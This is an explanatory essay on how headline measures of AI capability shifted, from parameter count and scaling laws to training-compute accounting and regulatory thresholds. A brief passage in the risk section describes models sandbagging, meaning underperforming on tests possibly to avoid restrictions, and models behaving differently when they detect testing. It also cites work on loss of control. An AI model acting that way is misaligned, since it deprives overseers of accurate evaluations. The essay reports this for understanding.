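# How the headline measure of AI capability kept changing, and what each one hid

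## What a headline metric is for, and what it has to stand in for

A headline metric is the single number that the public, the press and policymakers use at a given time to say how advanced AI is. Since about 2018, five kinds of number have been used this way: how many adjustable numbers a model contains, how much arithmetic was used to train it, how well it scores on standard tests, how long a task it can finish and, most recently, how much AI speeds up AI research. Journalists use the metric to compare this year's models with last year's. Legislators use it to decide which obligations apply to which companies, so a bad metric does more harm in law than in news coverage.

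All five are proxies, measurable stand-ins for a model's capability, which nobody can measure directly. Capability means which tasks a model can perform and how well. A model gets its abilities from a training process that adjusts an enormous collection of numbers until the outputs improve, whereas engineers write ordinary software line by line. None of those numbers is labelled with an ability such as chemistry or breaking into computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, says that the inner workings of models are poorly understood and warns that new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

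People measure either what went into a model, such as its size or the computing used to train it, or what comes out, such as test answers and completed work. Outputs are usually the safer measure, but they can mislead in both directions. A model may fail a test that it would pass with a better prompt, so it is very hard to prove that a model cannot do something dangerous. It may also pass a test and still do poorly at real work, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Ability also varies by subject, which an average score can hide. In one study cited in the report, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

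### The working vocabulary

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark that a language model reads or writes as a single unit. For example, a model may break "unbelievable" into "un", "believe" and "able" (USCC, *AI Technology Stack Glossary*, 2026). A language model produces text by predicting one likely token after another.

Training sets a model's parameters. Inference happens each time someone runs the finished model to get an answer. Both use floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A FLOP count measures the total work done. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed, and people loosely use the word "compute" for either.

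A toy case shows how the pieces fit. Suppose a model has one million parameters and trains on ten million tokens, roughly a hundred novels. A common estimate, which *Parcae* (2026), a paper on an unusual model design, takes from earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues, multiplies parameters by tokens by six:

6 × 1,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 60 trillion FLOP

Two of the six operations per parameter and token run the model forward to make a prediction, and the other four calculate how to correct it. Inference uses only the first two, so the toy model needs about six million FLOP to write the three tokens of "unbelievable". Real models are so much larger that people write their totals as powers of ten. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, which is more than a trillion times the toy model's total.

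Developers train AI models in stages. Pre-training comes first and uses the most computing. Developers train the model on vast and varied data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. Post-training can greatly change what a model does without adding any parameters.

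A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. MMLU, which dates from 2020, asks questions on subjects from genetics to international law, and random guessing earns 25%. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the best model of 2020 scored 43.9%. That figure is easy to print in a headline, but it is much harder to tell from it what paid work the model could do or what damage it could do to a power grid.

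### Three ingredients of risk

Capability is only part of what makes a model dangerous. The danger also depends on the model's disposition (what it tends to do when nobody has arranged the conditions for it) and its exposure (who can use it and with what access).

Researchers usually call a disposition a "propensity". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how AI systems might escape human control, defines capability as the behaviours a system can perform under ideal conditions, and propensity as those it tends to display in real use, with real prompts and safety mechanisms in place. It treats the setting in which people deploy a system separately from both. European regulators make a similar distinction. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for large models must consider not only capability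 but also propensities, such as a habit of making up facts, and "affordances", such as how much human oversight the model operates under.

The risk a model poses can change a good deal while its parameter count, training compute and published benchmark scores stay the same. For example, a developer that keeps a model skilled at finding software security flaws behind a monitored interface can watch for abuse, refuse requests and fix faults for every user at once. If the developer then publishes the weights, which make up most of the parameters, anyone can download the model, run it out of the developer's sight and retrain it to undo its safety training, and no one can recall the copies.

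Every headline metric measures capability at most, and some, such as training compute, are only proxies for it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how regulators might set limits, treats capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and training compute as a more distant one. Test scores are closer to capability than compute is, but a model's disposition can affect them. A model may perform below its real ability on a test, possibly to avoid restrictions, which is called "sandbagging". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use. If a model behaves differently when tested, its score is a worse measure of capability and still doesn't measure disposition.

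No number for disposition or exposure has ever become a headline measure, partly because nobody has a good one. *The Loss of Control Playbook* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities and propensities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, or on the level at which they would become critical. Exposure is easier to describe, but as a set of arrangements rather than a number. Access ranges from models that a company keeps entirely to itself, through paid interfaces and fine-tuning rights, to models that anyone may download and alter. One could rank those arrangements, but the ranking would leave out what the model is connected to and who is watching it.

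### Four questions to put to any metric

Since a proxy is unavoidable, the useful thing is to know what kind of proxy it is. Four questions bring out most of the differences:

1. What does it count?
2. How well does it track capability?
3. How early can anyone know it?
4. Can an outsider check it?

Two people can quote the same metric and mean different quantities. "Training compute" may or may not include post-training, and a test score may come from one attempt or the best of many.

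The second question is the one the public cares about, and it has to be asked again every year or so because a proxy can become less reliable. When most improvement came from making models bigger, size was a fair guide to ability. If improvement starts to come from somewhere else, size becomes a worse guide, even if it is still measured accurately.

Timing and checking matter most to lawmakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares possible legal thresholds by when a quantity first becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure and whether outside parties can measure it. If a developer learns only after release that a rule applied, a state can hardly require it to have handled its training data carefully. The report also cites earlier AI rules in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, which created a risk that hardly any would comply.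 Outsiders may be able to reproduce a risk evaluation, but to verify training compute they may need a way to monitor the developer's machines, and they may not be able to observe the size of the training data at all without access to the data.

A metric that does well on one question often does badly on another. A developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, which is a large part of its appeal to regulators, but that estimate is a forecast of inputs and is little guide to what the finished model can do. Tests of the finished model get closer to what people want to know, but they come after the money is spent. There may be no metric that does well on all four questions, and none of the five so far has.

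### Goodhart's law

Using a measure can also spoil it. The economist Charles Goodhart studied the British government's failed attempt to control inflation through targets for the money supply, and concluded that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open research, quotes the best-known version, from Strathern's 1997 article on university audits: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

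*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) examines how England measured its ambulance services. The government wanted fewer people to die of cardiac arrest. Survival depends on speed, so it set a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. From 2002 it also gave each ambulance service a public rating of zero to three stars, which depended heavily on whether the service met that target. Services with no stars were named as failing, and their chief executives could lose their jobs.

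The number of ambulance services reported to meet the eight-minute target rose from three out of 32 in 2000–01 to 26 out of 31 in 2004–05. Inspectors then plotted the response times. Accurately recorded times should tail off smoothly past eight minutes, with some noise, but one service had a large spike at exactly eight. Around a third of all services had "corrected" times by hand. The share of emergency calls classed as most urgent also varied fivefold between services, which can hardly have reflected real differences in how ill people were. Staff commonly complained that a response taking 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if it saved the patient's life.

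The pressure to meet the target made English ambulances faster, but it also made the record of their speed less trustworthy. The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections had added at most 6% to a service's performance, against gains of up to 20% since 1999. Wales had the same target without the star ratings, missed it, and went on to miss two easier ones. This evidence fits a moderate reading of Goodhart's law better than it fits the slogan. A measure under pressure may still carry information, but it no longer means quite what it did before.

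Bevan and Hamblin suggest a partial remedy: watch a second number that is closer to the real aim. If response times fall but no more patients' hearts restart, someone should ask how the times fell. The same check is useful in AI, where the most common form of the problem is a model trained on the questions later used to test it. Most developers do not currently track or disclose this, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A high score may therefore reflect memorized answers, and a new test or a trial in real work will often show whether it does.

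### Which number led, and when

The dates below are approximate, and one could argue for moving most of them by a year.

| Roughly when it led | Headline metric | What marked the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2021 | Parameter count | The language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) became known for their size |
| 2021 to 2025 | Benchmark scores | MMLU was the common yardstick; a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, followed in early 2025 |
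| 2023 to 2025 | Training compute | A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting line at 10^26 operations |
| 2025 to autumn 2026 | Task time horizon | A chart of task length by METR, a research group in Berkeley, became the best-known picture of AI progress |
| Late 2026 | Speed-up of AI research | Attention turned to how much AI contributes to building its successors |

The periods overlap because different audiences watched different numbers. In 2024 a company announcing a model would quote its MMLU score, while officials in Brussels and Washington were counting FLOP. The technology was also changing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes earlier gains largely to larger models, more data and more computing in initial training, and gains since the start of 2025 increasingly to post-training and extra computing at the time of use.

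Metrics stay in use after they leave the headlines. Developers still describe their models by parameter count and fill launch announcements with benchmark scores. Old metrics last longest in law, because changing a figure in a statute takes another round of legislation or rule-making. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York both set their thresholds at 10^26. New York's amended act was signed on March 27, 2026. Six days later, Lee published an article warning that METR's chart, which became prominent well after training compute did, might itself soon be obsolete.

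## Parameter count

A model's parameters are the numbers it uses to transform the signals passing through it, mostly by multiplication. The developer chooses how many there are when designing the model, and training changes only their values. The parameter count is therefore known early and easy to publicize, and for about three years it was also a reasonable guide to which model was better.

A model's parameter count depends on conventions. OpenAI first reported 117 million and 345 million parameters for the two smallest versions of its language model GPT-2, and later reported 124 million and 355 million for the same two. Researchers who study scaling often leave out the parameters that represent the vocabulary. These differences are small compared with the thousandfold growth that followed.

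### The size race of 2019 to 2021

The full GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced in February that the company would hold the full model back, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI instead published a version about 8% of the size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this "staged release" and meant it to give people time to study each model before the next. It treated size as a rough measure of danger, judging the May version riskier than the smallest one and substantially less risky than the largest.

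The results only partly supported that scale. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The version with 355 million parameters scored 6.07, the one with 774 million scored 6.72 and the full model scored 6.91. The last doubling in size added very little, and OpenAI treated this as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make GPT-2 models write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI found no strong evidence of actual misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Withholding the model could only have delayed the spread of similar ones. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters.

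GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI's paper on it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes it as ten times larger than any previous "non-sparse" language model, but most later coverage dropped the qualifier. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 mostly could not do. Reports with an audience in government adopted the parameter count. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) introduced GPT-3 by it and printed a chart in which average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rises with model size. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a workshop on GPT-3, reports one participant's remark that the growth of ability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics".

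New records then came quickly. In early 2021 Google passed a trillion parameters with the 1.6 trillion of Switch Transformer. That June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion, about 16,000 times as many as BERT, a well-known 2018 model. *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, presented it as breaking Google's record and as a sign of China's ambition to lead the world in AI. Microsoft and Nvidia built Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters. Its paper, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), calls it the largest "monolithic" model of its type. *Trillions of Parameters*, an AI newsletter's review of 2021, observed that rich companies were adding parameters partly "to flex their muscles". It also repeated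 a rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion.

### The scaling law behind the race

There was a scientific case for all this. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and recorded the loss of each, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. When the supply of training text was large enough not to matter, the loss followed a simple formula:

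L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13, that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their data. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of about 5%. By this formula, going from the size of GPT-2 to that of GPT-3 cuts the loss by about 30%, which raises the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token from roughly 10% to roughly 20%.

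The trend continued over six orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off. Kaplan and colleagues could also change the ratio of a model's width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. If a model's shape matters so little, its parameter count describes most of what is important about its design. This is probably the best argument for comparing models by parameter count.

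Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. Training compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, so a developer who doubles the model without adding compute has to halve the text. They estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73 and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.27. With 100 times more compute, a developer following the advice would build a model 29 times bigger and train it on only 3.5 times more text.

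In the fits by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the data lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the model's size does. They still favored size because, as they explained it, a larger model learns more from each token and so needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites this explanation. Developers followed the advice, and most of the large models of the next two years trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

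### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) re-estimated the best split between model size and training text with a better experiment, and got a different answer. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the split in three ways.

In the first, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and looked up which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried a range of model sizes within each. The losses formed a valley: small models lacked capacity, large ones had seen too little text, and the lowest point marked the best size for that budget. In the third, they fitted one equation to all the results:

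L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Adding parameters shrinks the second term but not the third, so a developer who keeps enlarging a model on the same 300 billion tokens gets less and less improvement for the money.

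All three methods showed that model size and the amount of training text should grow in about equal proportion. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 for Kaplan and colleagues. With 100 times as much compute, a developer should therefore make the model about ten times as big and use about ten times as much text. The first method projected 20.2 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion tokens for one with 1 trillion. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these projections.

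Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a run, and the model improves a good deal as they do. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their runs and measured losses partway through, when the rate was still high. This made training on less text look less effective than it would have been with a schedule that ended at that point, which distorted the estimate of how model size and the amount of text should grow. Many of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained also had under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

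By the new rule, the giants of 2020 and 2021 had seen far too little text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 43.9% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | not given |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 67.6% |

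The last two rows directly test parameter count as a measure of capability. Gopher was DeepMind's largest language model. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU and worse on only four. On BIG-bench, a set of varied reasoning and knowledge tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4%. Its MMLU score was also higher than professional-standard forecasters had predicted for the best model of June 2023, more than a year later.

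The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a different optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer, and its larger training set was more likely to include test questions. Two large runs also can't establish an exact ratio of parameters to training text, and Hoffmann and colleagues thought they might still be overestimating the best model size for the largest compute budgets. But Chinchilla beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a model seven times its size, on nearly all the tests the two had in common, so after March 2022 nobody could safely assume that a model with more parameters was better.

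### Total and active parameters

Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0 had already made parameter count a weaker measure of capability in another way. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla are "dense" models, which use essentially all their parameters on every token. Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers replace the usual single block of parameters with many parallel blocks, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to one of them, leaving the others unused. Adding experts therefore increases the parameter count without increasing the arithmetic per token.

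*Switch Transformers*, a 2021 Google paper, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters and 2,048 experts in each expert layer. The model needed about a seventh of the arithmetic of T5-XXL, a dense model with 11 billion parameters. A second Switch model had 395 billion parameters but did about seven times as much arithmetic per token as the larger one. It scored 89.6 on SQuAD, a reading test, against the larger model's 87.7, although the two predicted text about equally well. Google's researchers wrote that the relationship between parameters, arithmetic and final quality was poorly understood. But extra parameters did help the Switch models predict text better than dense models at equal compute, and the gains carried over better to tests of knowledge than to tests of reasoning.

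The comparison between Wu Dao and GPT-3 was therefore misleading. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* repeats the creators' boast that Wu Dao has ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 and, further down, credits a mixture-of-experts framework with making a trillion-parameter model possible. Most newspaper readers, unlike engineers, could not infer from this that the two parameter counts weren't comparable.

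Developers of mixture-of-experts models now usually publish both the total number of parameters and the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts in its expert layers and uses 16 of them for each token, plus two that are always on. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses fewer for each token.

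Other recent open-weight models have similar ratios. The figures below come from *Kimi K2* (2025), the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) on a model for South Korea's national AI programme, and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 21 |
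| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 16 |

A.X K2's developers raised the number of experts from 192 in the previous version to 256 but kept the active parameter count at 33 billion, so the headline total grew while the computation per token hardly changed. Neither the total nor the active count ranks these models reliably. *K2-Horizon* reports first or second place among open-weight models on most tests of coding and of multi-step work with software tools, although all but one of the rivals activate more parameters. The model does worse on recalling facts and on hard science.

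The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 16 per total parameter and 480 per active parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the rule to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, so their results don't show which count to use.

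### The end of disclosure

OpenAI stopped publishing parameter counts in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or data, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI promised to share more with selected outsiders. The other leading developers of closed models have mostly adopted the same policy.

Outsiders had to guess parameter counts, and their guesses varied enormously. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) put GPT-4 at about 17 trillion parameters by extrapolating from the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, and at about 1.1 trillion by assuming it was a mixture-of-experts model. Because two estimates in the same paper differed by a factor of 15, parameter count was no longer much use for comparing the best closed models.

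By then the parameter count was perhaps the least important thing OpenAI had withheld, since Chinchilla had shown how much a model's performance depends on its training text. Open-weight developers don't say much about that text either. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open models, or groups of models, against 24 disclosure requirements. Thirty-seven disclosed the size of their training data, but only three met the requirement on which subject areas the data covered, and only two met the requirement on total training compute. None adequately reported how far the training text overlapped with common tests. Newer releases often scored lower than older ones. DeepSeek's models, for example, fell from 6 to 3 over successive versions.

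### Which risks the count exposed and which it missed

While parameter count was the headline measure, it drew attention to a concentration of power. Training GPT-3 took large teams and a lot of hardware, and a participant in the workshop on GPT-3 compared the effort to a particle accelerator experiment. Few universities could afford that, and fewer governments had anything similar. People who followed parameter counts could see early that a handful of companies would build the largest models.

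Parameter count also indicated how much hardware someone would need to run a stolen or released model. Running a model at a useful speed generally requires enough fast memory to hold all its parameters. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes and fits on a laptop, while GPT-3 takes up about 350 gigabytes and needs a rack of specialised chips. Someone who stole GPT-3 would still have needed a small data centre's worth of equipment to offer it to many users. This barrier is lower for a model like Chinchilla, which performs better than Gopher with a quarter of the memory.

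The most serious thing parameter count missed was how long a model had trained. A dense model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would use more training compute than Gopher did, but its file would be 35 times smaller. Developers have good reason to train small models on well over 20 tokens per parameter, because they pay for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model. Anyone watching for large parameter counts would overlook such a model, and it would be much easier to steal, copy and run on cheap hardware. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, adds to the problem.

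Parameter count also leaves out a model's training data and any later training. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and its Kimi website describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training. Both have 2.8 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while K3.1 Pro solved 81%. Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before the release, and a version that kept the material solved 90.5%. A regulator who tracked only parameter count would have missed this improvement in the ability that mattered most for security.

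### The case for keeping it

When a model's weights are public, parameter count is still the easiest headline metric for an outsider to check, because anyone can download the weights and count them. The public page for the weights of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Nobody can work out training compute or the contents of the training data from the files in this way. For closed models, outsiders have to rely on the developer's figure, if it publishes one.

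Active parameters give a good idea of how much arithmetic each token takes, while total parameters determine how much memory the model needs. All the experts must be in memory because the router may send the next token to any of them. Moonshot stores most of K3's parameters in four bits each, or half a byte, so the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes. That is more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Dell lists K3 as compatible with one of its servers for Nvidia's B300 chips. A company or a well-funded criminal group could rent such a server, but a hobbyist would struggle to pay for it.

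Size has also kept some of its prestige. Moonshot introduced K3 on its Kimi website as "An Open 3T-Class Model" and noted that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. The Beijing government's announcement, *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), also led with the record. Size is weak evidence of capability, but prospective users can use it to work out what hardware to buy.

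## Training compute: how it is counted and why regulators chose it

A small model trained for a long time can outperform a much larger one trained briefly. Parameter count doesn't reflect the length of training, but training compute does, because it grows with both the size of the model and the amount of training text. People usually estimate it by counting the operations that the model's design requires, or by working out how much arithmetic the chips could have done in the time they ran.

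### Counting operations

The operation count uses the formula from the earlier toy example, which is six operations per parameter for each training token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, as Lockwood notes in *Llama 3.1*. It trained a smaller model in the same family, with 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens.

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

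6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's own paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same 3.8 × 10^25 as the budget for the larger model.

For a mixture-of-experts model, the correct parameter count to use is the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, follows this convention. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all one trillion parameters would give a figure 31 times too high.

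Smaller errors come from the inputs and from the formula itself. Many papers give Gopher's training text as 300 billion tokens, but *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 325 billion, which raises the compute total by 8%. The formula also leaves out most of the work of attention, in which the model compares each token with others in the same text, so longer texts need more comparisons per token. The chip maker NVIDIA puts the work for one training sequence of Llama 3.1 405B at 2.17 × 10^16 operations. If the sequence has 8,192 tokens, as in NVIDIA's example, that is about 9% more than the formula gives.

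### Counting chip time

The hardware method multiplies four things:

compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

Meta trained the 405B model on NVIDIA H100 chips, up to 16,384 at once. According to NVIDIA, an H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Chips never sustain their peak in a large run, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Meta reported reaching 38% to 43% of it. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page for the model family, gives the number of chips and the time as a single figure of 30.84 million chip-hours, equivalent to 16,384 chips running for 78 days. At 40% of peak:

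30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about 16% above the operation count. Attention could explain more than half of the gap. The chip-hours may also include restarts after faults, or work done after the main run.

The two methods agree less well on the 70B model. Its 7 million chip-hours come to about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP at the same 40%, nearly 60% more than the operation count. The most likely reason is that the smaller model ran at a lower share of peak, since Meta published that share only for the larger one. The gap matters mainly because the EU's legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The chip-hour estimate puts the model almost exactly at the threshold, while the operation count puts it well below.

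An outsider can use the hardware method without knowing the model's design, if they know roughly which chips ran and for how long. They also have to guess the number format. An H100's peak doubles to 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so wrongly assuming that format doubles the estimate. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes both methods and the need for a standard way to apply them, particularly to models with complicated designs.

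### What belongs in the total

Every method requires deciding which computation to count, and this choice can affect the total more than any of the errors above. Besides the one successful training run, a finished model depends on experiments, abandoned versions, training text generated by other models, and later rounds of reinforcement learning.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, favours a narrow count. Its *Issue Brief* recommends leaving out discarded versions, which it says contribute no information directly to the final model. It would also leave out recomputation. Developers short of memory often throw away intermediate results and calculate them again later, and doing this for the whole model takes eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, but NVIDIA's figure suggests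 that the usual formula would miss that standard for Llama 3.1 405B.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) starts from the opposite rule, that developers should count everything a project used, except open resources that already existed and work done only to reduce risks to society. This broad count describes what a developer needed to produce a model, while the Forum's narrower count describes the model itself.

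A 2025 article by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, and staff of Google DeepMind gives some of the amounts involved. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so the choice of what to count hardly mattered. Developers have since used more compute for other things. Generating artificial text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training, which is unusually high. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much as pre-training. Experiments probably use the most compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to research and experiments and the rest to final training runs.

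Applying those proportions to a hypothetical model the size of Llama 3.1 405B gives totals that differ almost threefold:

| What the count includes | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Plus synthetic data, at phi-4's proportion | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, at R1-Zero's proportion | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Plus experiments and failed runs, if they equal all of the above | 1.1 × 10^26 |

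Every row describes the same model, but only the last total exceeds the 10^26 threshold that several American rules have used. Official rules differ on whether to count the items in the middle rows. The EU counts synthetic data and fine-tuning, whereas the American executive order of 2023 did not count synthetic data. Epoch AI's own estimates include pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data.

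### How compute became the headline

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) contained the first famous chart of training compute. OpenAI estimated the compute used to train a selection of well-known AI systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. Training compute had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Moore's law, the long-standing trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

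OpenAI chose to measure the compute used to train a single model, instead of the speed of a chip or the size of a data centre, because it expected this to be the best guide to how powerful the best models were. New algorithms and better data also mattered but were hard to track. Depending on what details had been published, OpenAI either counted the training operations directly or estimated them from the chips' speed and running time, and it used both methods where it could. For AlexNet, the direct count gave 4.7 × 10^17 operations. The estimate was 5.0 × 10^17, based on two graphics chips running for five to six days at an assumed third of their peak speed. The methods disagreed by about 40% for a later system that designed neural networks. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which was enough for a chart covering a 300,000-fold range.

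The growth rate OpenAI reported did not last. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 milestone systems, compared with about 15 in OpenAI's original analysis, and found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. It also cites Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. At OpenAI's rate, GPT-3 would have used several hundred times as much.

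Sevilla and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement by fitting their own data over OpenAI's period. A single line through all 31 systems gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result, so the methods of counting did not explain the disagreement. They proposed that OpenAI had mixed two groups of systems. From late 2015, a few corporations began spending far more on projects such as AlphaGo than the earlier trend would have predicted, and fitting one line to both ordinary and very large projects made that jump in budgets look like a steep rate of growth. This explanation is plausible, but only seven of the very large systems fell within the period, and the researchers first picked them out by eye. They also considered the possibility that there was a single trend that slowed down.

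Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. It lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run.

| Models measured | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
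| Milestone systems of ordinary scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| The largest milestone systems | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| Leading language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

At the fivefold annual growth rate of training compute, a threefold difference in what people count equals about eight months of growth. That difference hardly changes a chart of the past decade, but it can determine whether a company has a legal duty this year.

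### The case for a first filter

By 2023 regulators wanted a way to identify the few models that might cause large-scale harm. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most systematic defence of using compute for this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo and colleagues), published by the Institute for Law and AI, makes much the same case for a legal audience.

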